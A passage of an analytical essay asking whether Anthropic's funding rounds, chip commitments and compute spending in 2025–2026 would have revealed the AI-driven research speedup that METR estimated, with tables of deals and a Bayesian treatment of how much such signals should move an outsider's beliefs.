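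Training time can limit a lab's progress even when it has enough chips. A frontier training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. A lab can keep improving one model instead of starting again, and more efficient training shortens the run needed to reach a given level of performance. But if a lab always uses its latest software to train the best model it can, each generation may still occupy the cluster for months.

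### The case for ordering early

The strongest reason to expect early purchases is that better software makes each chip more valuable. If efficiency rises tenfold, a chip can do ten times as much work for customers or run ten times as many AI researchers. If a developer can order chips today at a fixed price and expects its software to be far better when they arrive, it should want them even if it has plenty now.

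Somewhat oddly, this reasoning works best where the developer is least short of compute. With σ at 2.58, an extra research chip adds about 1.4 times as much to the pace after the tenfold rise as at the start. With σ at zero, it adds about a fifth as much, because an extra chip can run only a few more experiments and each discovery has become harder. If researchers can substitute for experiments, the developer can make progress without new chips but still gains a lot from adding them.

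Waiting for a shortage would also be poor planning when chips take a year or more to arrive. A developer that orders from forecasts, as Anthropic does, will order when it first expects a loop to need chips. Competition strengthens the incentive to order early, since a rival may otherwise reserve the capacity first.

Early orders might not be large, for several reasons. If other developers also expect a research loop, chip sellers can raise their prices and keep much of the gain. A company that could go bankrupt by overordering will also hesitate to order chips in anticipation of a loop that may not happen. And if managers expect the loop to end within months, new chips would arrive too late to speed it up, although they would be very useful afterward for running whatever it had produced.

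### Chips already on order

A developer that wants more chips as soon as a loop begins may not need to place a new order, because it already has many on the way. By November 2026, Anthropic had signed commitments worth hundreds of billions of dollars, most of them before it told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, half for research and half for customers, and expects 200,000 more over the next year. It had planned to keep the equal split, giving each side 150,000. When its research speeds up, it gives researchers 75,000 of the new chips it had meant for customers. Research ends the year with 225,000 chips, which is four and a half times what it started with and 50% more than planned. Customers end with 75,000, still more than the 50,000 they had before. The developer has greatly changed how it uses its chips without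 signing any new contracts, and its suppliers deliver exactly what everyone expected.

The faster a developer is already growing, the more new demand it can meet from deliveries already scheduled. According to You's analysis, Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, spending grows 50% in three and a half months and triples in nine and a half. If a loop made the company want 50% more compute, the company could cover much of the shortage by waiting a few months for scheduled deliveries and reserving them for research.

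This only partly answers the argument for early orders. The developer would eventually have to replace the capacity it had taken from future customers, and a forward-looking developer would order more for later years. But it could delay that order until it knew whether the loop was real, and the order would then look to outsiders like an ordinary expansion to meet customer demand.

A developer with few chips on order would have to find more compute elsewhere. Epoch AI points out that the leading labs don't use most of the world's AI compute, so for now they can expand faster than the total supply grows by taking a larger share of it, if they can find clusters to rent.

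### How much compute do the best models use?

Recent history provides some evidence on whether capability can grow faster than purchases would suggest. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article on how developers might slow their progress together, states that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Jared Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, added that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders have typically overestimated the number of operations.

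A run of that size is small next to Anthropic's total capacity. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of full speed, the company's estimated 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could together have completed 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half days. In practice a developer uses fewer chips for longer, but the run still uses less than 1% of the computing that hardware can do in a year. The size of a developer's chip orders is therefore a poor guide to the size of its training runs, and it could produce a much better model without any unusual purchase.

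The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more. According to the same discussion, Anthropic has clarified that its figure includes the later stages of training, in which a model practices tasks such as writing code.

Those later stages have produced some of the largest gains for the least compute. In a 2025 article written with members of Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI had probably built by training GPT-4o to reason at length. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of hard science questions and from 50% to 95% on difficult mathematics problems. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used in GPT-4o's original training, though o1 also used more compute to answer each question.

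Kaplan has seen the numbers that outsiders have to guess, so his statement is good evidence that software was the larger source of recent gains, but it doesn't show that those gains would have happened on fixed hardware. Anthropic's compute was growing very quickly at the time, and a lab can use a modest amount of compute for its final training run after using far more on the experiments that made the run efficient. Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

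METR's assessment of Anthropic leaves the same uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That could mean that AI researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, or that Anthropic has enough chips arriving to avoid one.

### Before, at or after the limit

A developer reaches its compute limit when a lack of chips is holding research back and it has none left that it is willing to move from other uses. It reaches this limit sooner if σ is low or if it already gives most of its compute to research. Its purchases could rise before or after that point.

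| When purchases rise | Conditions | What the developer buys |
|---|---|---|
| Before the limit | Managers foresee the loop, expect chips to become more valuable, and can afford to be wrong | Long-term capacity for delivery a year or more ahead |
| At the limit | The loop surprises managers, few chips are due soon, and someone has a cluster to rent | Short-term capacity, at a high price |
| After the limit, or not at all | No one has chips to spare, the developer can't pay for them, or deliveries already due meet the new demand | Nothing unusual while research is speeding up |

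The speed of the loop may matter more than σ. If research accelerates over several years, managers have time to notice, chips have time to arrive, and even a cautious company will probably increase its orders before it reaches the limit. If the acceleration takes less than a year, newly ordered chips can't arrive in time to affect it. The developer would have to rent chips immediately, reassign chips that serve customers, or redirect deliveries already due, and only renting would require a new purchase.

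## Did the money move when Anthropic's research sped up?

Anthropic is the only developer whose financial record outsiders can compare with a measurement of research made from inside the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded on November 5, 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Most of Anthropic's funding rounds and large compute deals from the same months are public, so we can ask whether anyone following them would have noticed the speedup.

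### What METR measured

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access and free tokens.

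The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR found that these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

This result depends partly on models that Anthropic hadn't released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that an earlier estimate in one of Anthropic's system cards was about 1.7, and that newer internal models raised it to 1.9. Mowshowitz writes that with only the public models, someone could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

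METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. The interviews suggest that AI helped by letting staff try far more experiments. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, relates that they used to skip some because each idea took a day or two to implement. In informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

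A twelvefold speedup for researchers could be compatible with models improving twice as fast. Cotra (2026), who is at METR but didn't work on the assessment, works backward from the doubling in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, so if training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms require both labor and experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of experiments doesn't speed up, labor has to increase by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to about ten times.

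### How firm is the estimate?

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

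METR's overall judgment of "around twice" also drew on other evidence, and its team did not all agree. METR said a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The scores may not reflect progress on open-ended work because they come from well-specified tasks, which AI systems increasingly get right.

The causes are less certain than the speedup itself. METR thought that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the speedup. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow stretch before then. The speedup is hard to compare with Anthropic's purchases because outsiders don't know in which month AI began to account for most of it.

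Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures and details of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

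Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, the company put the speedup from AI below twofold. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, though the company thought this more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

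Both sets of estimates come from Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be. But Anthropic had little reason in August to exaggerate a speedup that would trigger its own safety commitments. Research probably did speed up, though it is much less certain that the factor was close to two.

### Experiments need chips too

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. But Tadepalli argues that extra compute for testing research ideas explains a large part of the acceleration. If so, the speedup should have affected what Anthropic bought.

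In Greenblatt's model, a developer whose AI doubles effective research labor must also double its research compute to double the pace of progress. Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic increased the two together, in which case AI gets 55% of the credit and compute 45%, matching the model's exponents for labor and compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's article, divides the 80% that METR credits to AI into 44 points for AI and 36 for research compute. METR's interviews offer some support, since one researcher told the evaluators that they were now "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

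Tadepalli's argument is weakest where he infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives. He assumes that each additional unit of research compute costs the same, but concedes that this is probably false. By his numbers, AI would account for the full 80% only if the cost of extra research compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of that cost. In the first half of 2026, the company earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, so each dollar of serving costs brought in nearly $7. Taking chips away from customers would therefore have been much more expensive than renting more, even if short-term compute cost about 50% more than compute under long contracts. AI's share depends on how many chips Anthropic could find to rent, and could reasonably lie anywhere between 44% and 80%.

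Spending on research compute did grow. The earlier rough estimate for the first half of 2026 was $6.5 billion, almost as much as the $6.8 billion Anthropic reportedly spent on all cloud compute in 2025. But the company's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, so a large increase in research compute was normal and doesn't show that managers were responding to faster research.

### The rounds and deals in order

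Anthropic (2025) announced the first funding round in the period, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic lands $183 billion valuation, hits $5 billion annual revenue run rate* gives Anthropic's sales at the time. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (2025) covers the first Google deal (TPUs are Google's AI chips). The amounts and valuations of the 2026 rounds come from inter.capital, a secondary source. The later commitments come from Anthropic's S-1 and its amendments.

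| Date | Round, deal or disclosure | Run-rate revenue | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2, 2025 | Funding round: $13 billion at a $183 billion valuation | $5 billion | Before |
| September 4, 2025 | Broadcom discloses an order of more than $10 billion from an unnamed customer, later identified as Anthropic | | Before |
| October 23, 2025 | Google: up to one million TPUs, worth tens of billions of dollars, with over a gigawatt due in 2026 | | Around the start |
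| November 2025 | $50 billion US data center plan; Microsoft cloud contract | Under $9 billion | First weeks |
| December 11, 2025 | Broadcom discloses a further $11 billion order | $9 billion at year-end | First months |
| February 12, 2026 | Funding round: $29.2 billion at $380 billion | $14 billion | During |
| April 6, 2026 | Google and Broadcom: about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 | Over $30 billion | During |
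| April 20, 2026 | Amazon: over $100 billion of cloud spending in ten years; Amazon invests $5 billion and may add $20 billion | | During |
| April 2026 | Google invests $10 billion at $380 billion | | During |
| May 6, 2026 | SpaceX: immediate use of an existing cluster | | During |
| May 28, 2026 | Funding round: $65 billion at $965 billion, including $15 billion already promised by cloud companies | $47 billion | During |
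| June 30, 2026 | Purchase commitments reach $265.6 billion, and leases not yet started reach $321.4 billion | | During |
| September–October 2026 | Larger SpaceX agreements appear in the draft and public S-1 | About $68 billion, from third-quarter revenue | During |
| November 2 and 10, 2026 | Amendments put total commitments at $895.4 billion, then $900.9 billion | | After METR's data end |

METR found the faster pace still under way in October 2026, so nothing in the table came after the acceleration. The November totals are later than METR's data, but they include contracts that Anthropic had signed months earlier.

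The first Google deal almost certainly wasn't a response to faster research. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Google in Talks on Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Deal* (2025) reported that the companies were still negotiating the day before they announced the deal, so the talks must have begun by the time METR's faster period did. Google Cloud (2025) said that Anthropic would use the chips to train and serve Claude models, but didn't specify how much would go to research. The first Broadcom order and the September funding round came even earlier.

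Anthropic's hardware orders may have contributed to the research speedup rather than resulted from it. Hardware ordered in the fall of 2025 began arriving in 2026, when it could run the extra experiments that Tadepalli thinks contributed to the speedup. If so, an outsider would have been wrong to read the orders as evidence that research had already sped up.

The timing of the spring deals fits a response to faster research better. By the earlier estimates, a developer typically takes about 20 weeks to go from a change in the lab to a signed deal. Twenty weeks after mid-October 2025 is early March 2026, a month before the Google, Amazon and SpaceX deals. But revenue took off in the same months, so the deals could equally have been a response to sales. Anthropic also admitted in its S-1 that it had once recognized an acceleration only afterward. If it meant this one, the managers who signed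 the deals in April may not have known about it.

Anthropic's actual compute spending barely departed from its trend in the third quarter of 2026, when METR was measuring a doubled pace of research. If spending had kept growing about fourfold a year from the $6.8 billion reported for 2025, it would have reached roughly $8 billion that quarter. It was $9.9 billion, and the higher price of short-term compute could explain most of the difference. The comparison is rough because the 2025 figure may not cover quite the same costs.

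Purchase commitments and unstarted leases together rose from about $105 billion at the end of 2025 to about $587 billion six months later, though some contracts may count in both categories.

### What else could explain the commitments?

Customer demand is the most obvious explanation for the growth in commitments. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, together about 1,300% more than in the first half of 2025. Commitments grew 5.6-fold in the first half of the year, while run-rate revenue grew 5.2-fold between the end of December and late May. Anthropic would have signed about as much if it had simply kept its commitments in proportion to its sales.

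Sales growth can even explain the deals of late 2025, which look very large for a company with a run-rate of $9 billion. Anthropic's run-rate had grown ninefold in a year, from $1 billion. If managers expected the same growth again, they would have forecast $81 billion by the end of 2026, which would make a $50 billion plan spread over several years look cautious.

Some of the orders that Anthropic placed to meet demand may still be an indirect result of the research acceleration, because faster research produces better models sooner, and better models attract customers. But an outsider can't infer much about research from a surge in sales, which can have many other causes, such as a good product built on an ordinary model.

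Another difficulty in detecting an acceleration from revenue is that total growth speeds up as faster-growing companies gain share, even if no company grows any faster than before. In an earlier attempt, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, and found that it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so an increase in Anthropic's share would by itself speed up total growth. To use invented shares, if one company grows 3.5-fold and the other tenfold, the total grows 4.2-fold when the faster company has 10% of sales and 6.8-fold when it has half.

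Competition for scarce chips explains the timing and length of the contracts better than their total size. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. That left plenty for whichever developer signed first. OpenAI also signed early, agreeing to a contract with Oracle worth about $300 billion in the summer or early fall of 2025, before the period in which METR found faster progress at Anthropic.

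Cheap capital made it easier to pay, but Anthropic's valuations don't suggest that investors had priced in a research breakthrough. Investors paid about 37 times run-rate revenue in September 2025, 27 times in February 2026 and 21 times in May. Between the last two rounds, the share price rose 2.3-fold, from $259.14 to $589.01, while run-rate revenue rose 3.4-fold. Investors who had learned of a working research loop would probably have paid more for each dollar of sales. But multiples often fall as companies grow, so the decline doesn't prove that investors knew nothing.

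The April investments would have been particularly misleading. Amazon and Google invested at February's valuation of $380 billion, although run-rate revenue had more than doubled since then. An outsider who took that as a new valuation would have concluded that Anthropic's value hadn't risen, but a month later investors valued it at $965 billion.

A company of Anthropic's size could make such promises because its suppliers helped with the financing. Amazon may invest up to $25 billion, a quarter of the $100 billion that Anthropic agreed to spend on Amazon's cloud. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone call the financing of Anthropic's leased chips the first transaction in a platform meant to support more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers through 2028, according to Epoch AI. All three would have had a reason to offer this money whether or not Anthropic's research was speeding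 up, because Broadcom sells the hardware and the investment firms earn interest.

Customer demand and supplier financing together can explain nearly everything in the table. That leaves no unexplained jump in spending to attribute to research, though managers may still have considered their research when they signed.

### A test that would have missed the speedup

To separate these explanations, an outsider needs patterns that some of them predict and others don't.

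| Explanation | Pattern to expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Faster research | Research compute grows faster than revenue | It almost certainly grew more slowly |
| Customer demand | Commitments grow about as fast as revenue | They did, in the first half of 2026 |
| Scarce chips | Rivals sign early too, and rental prices rise | Both happened |
| Cheap capital | Valuations rise faster than sales | Anthropic's rose more slowly |
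| Supplier financing | Large orders go to suppliers that invest, lend or give guarantees | Many did, though SpaceX is an exception |

The test in the first row would have given the wrong result here, although it looks like the best test of a research loop because extra research compute brings in no sales right away. Anthropic spent $1.60 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in 2025, about 70 cents in the first quarter of 2026 and 48 cents in the second. Expensive short-term rentals then helped raise the figure to 58 cents in the third quarter.

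Those figures combine research with serving, but the conclusion holds for research alone. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times as high as a year earlier. If spending on research compute had grown as fast, the $6.5 billion estimate implies that Anthropic spent only about $460 million on it in the first half of 2025. Revenue in that half was about $1.2 billion, so at the 2025 ratio of compute spending to revenue, total compute would have cost around $1.9 billion. Serving would then have taken the other $1.4 billion, which is more than customers paid, so Anthropic was surely using a larger share of its compute for research.

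The test failed because sales grew so much. If a company doubles its pace of research and triples its research compute while its sales grow 14-fold, the change won't be visible in a ratio that divides by sales. The test would work better on a developer with steady sales.

A more reliable test would compare research compute with its past trend. Outsiders can't do this with the figures in Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), which are totals for research, training and customer use combined. Anthropic published a snapshot of its compute allocation in September 2026, but outsiders would need the same measurement from before the acceleration to see a change.

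### How much should one order change an outsider's mind?

Suppose that an outsider initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer's research has accelerated. The developer then signs a large compute contract. The outsider considers such an order 90% likely if research has accelerated and 75% likely if it hasn't, because a developer with fast-growing sales orders a lot of compute anyway. These numbers are illustrative. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

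(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.75) = 0.09 ÷ 0.765 ≈ 12%.

The order is weak evidence that research is accelerating. Even if every developer with accelerating research placed a large order, the probability of acceleration given an order would still be only 13%, because a developer whose research isn't accelerating has a 75% chance of placing one too.

Now suppose the developer states in a securities filing that AI has greatly accelerated its research. The outsider thinks the developer would say this 40% of the time if it were true and 2% of the time if it weren't, for a likelihood ratio of 20. The probability then rises from 10% to about 69%. Such a statement can be strong evidence even if it is rare among developers whose research is accelerating, as long as it is much rarer among other developers.

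| Starting probability | Large order (ratio 1.2) | Order far beyond what sales explain (ratio 3) | Statement the company gains from making (ratio 5) | Statement in a filing (ratio 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 9% | 29% |
| 10% | 12% | 25% | 36% | 69% |
| 30% | 34% | 56% | 68% | 90% |
| 50% | 55% | 75% | 83% | 95% |

The starting probability matters a great deal for the statement but very little for the ordinary order. By the fall of 2026, 10% was probably too low for Anthropic, which had already reported that Claude wrote most of its code and led about a quarter of its research work. An outsider who started at 50% would have been nearly certain after the filing.

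The ratio of 20 could be too high, because Anthropic stood to gain from telling investors that its research was speeding up, and it based that claim partly on forecasts. The column for a ratio of 5 applies if a developer without an acceleration would make the statement 8% of the time instead of 2%.

Adding up several pieces of evidence is risky when they aren't independent. Six large orders, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise the probability from 10% to 25% if they were independent. Anthropic's spring deals weren't independent, because the same surge in sales could have prompted all of them, so together they should count for only slightly more than one deal. It would take 17 independent orders to match the filing statement. METR's assessment and the filing also overlap, since both draw on Anthropic's internal data.

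For an outsider, the absence of a large order would be stronger evidence than an order. On the same assumptions, a developer would have a 10% chance of placing no large order if its research had accelerated and a 25% chance if it hadn't, so seeing no order lowers the estimated probability of acceleration from 10% to about 4%. But this could be badly wrong for a fast loop, which might run on chips the developer already had.

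Anthropic's case isn't enough to estimate the missing probabilities. To estimate how often developers place large orders without faster research, someone would have to measure the pace of research inside several developers, including some where it hadn't changed. Anthropic also agreed to give METR access, and a developer that wanted to hide its progress might buy differently. Anthropic's extraordinary sales growth could have hidden a financial response to the speedup that would be obvious at another developer. And a twofold speedup in which people still make most of the important decisions is a poor guide to what a company would buy during a tenfold one.

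### What changed forecasters' minds

On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors considered it likely that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author who expected it soonest had given even odds of its arriving before 2029. The update's main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab.

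Cotra called METR's findings the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She also cited Anthropic's S-1, but only the risk factors, not the accounts. There the company warned that it might soon meet its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Cotra compared METR's results with the definition of that threshold and concluded that Anthropic had apparently crossed it already.

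Mowshowitz was less surprised and thought others should have seen it coming. He pointed out that, about six weeks earlier, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5-fold. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year. Todd, who had once looked for an acceleration in revenue, now extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude does. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027.

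A clue had also appeared in the summer. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note, Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed with him. His estimate was about researchers' output, so it didn't establish that the models were improving faster. But it appeared four months before METR's assessment and used a number that Anthropic had published voluntarily.

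That fall, a week before METR published its assessment, Williams concluded after reading all 421 pages of the S-1 that the biggest open question about Anthropic's finances was why revenue hadn't grown faster in the third quarter.
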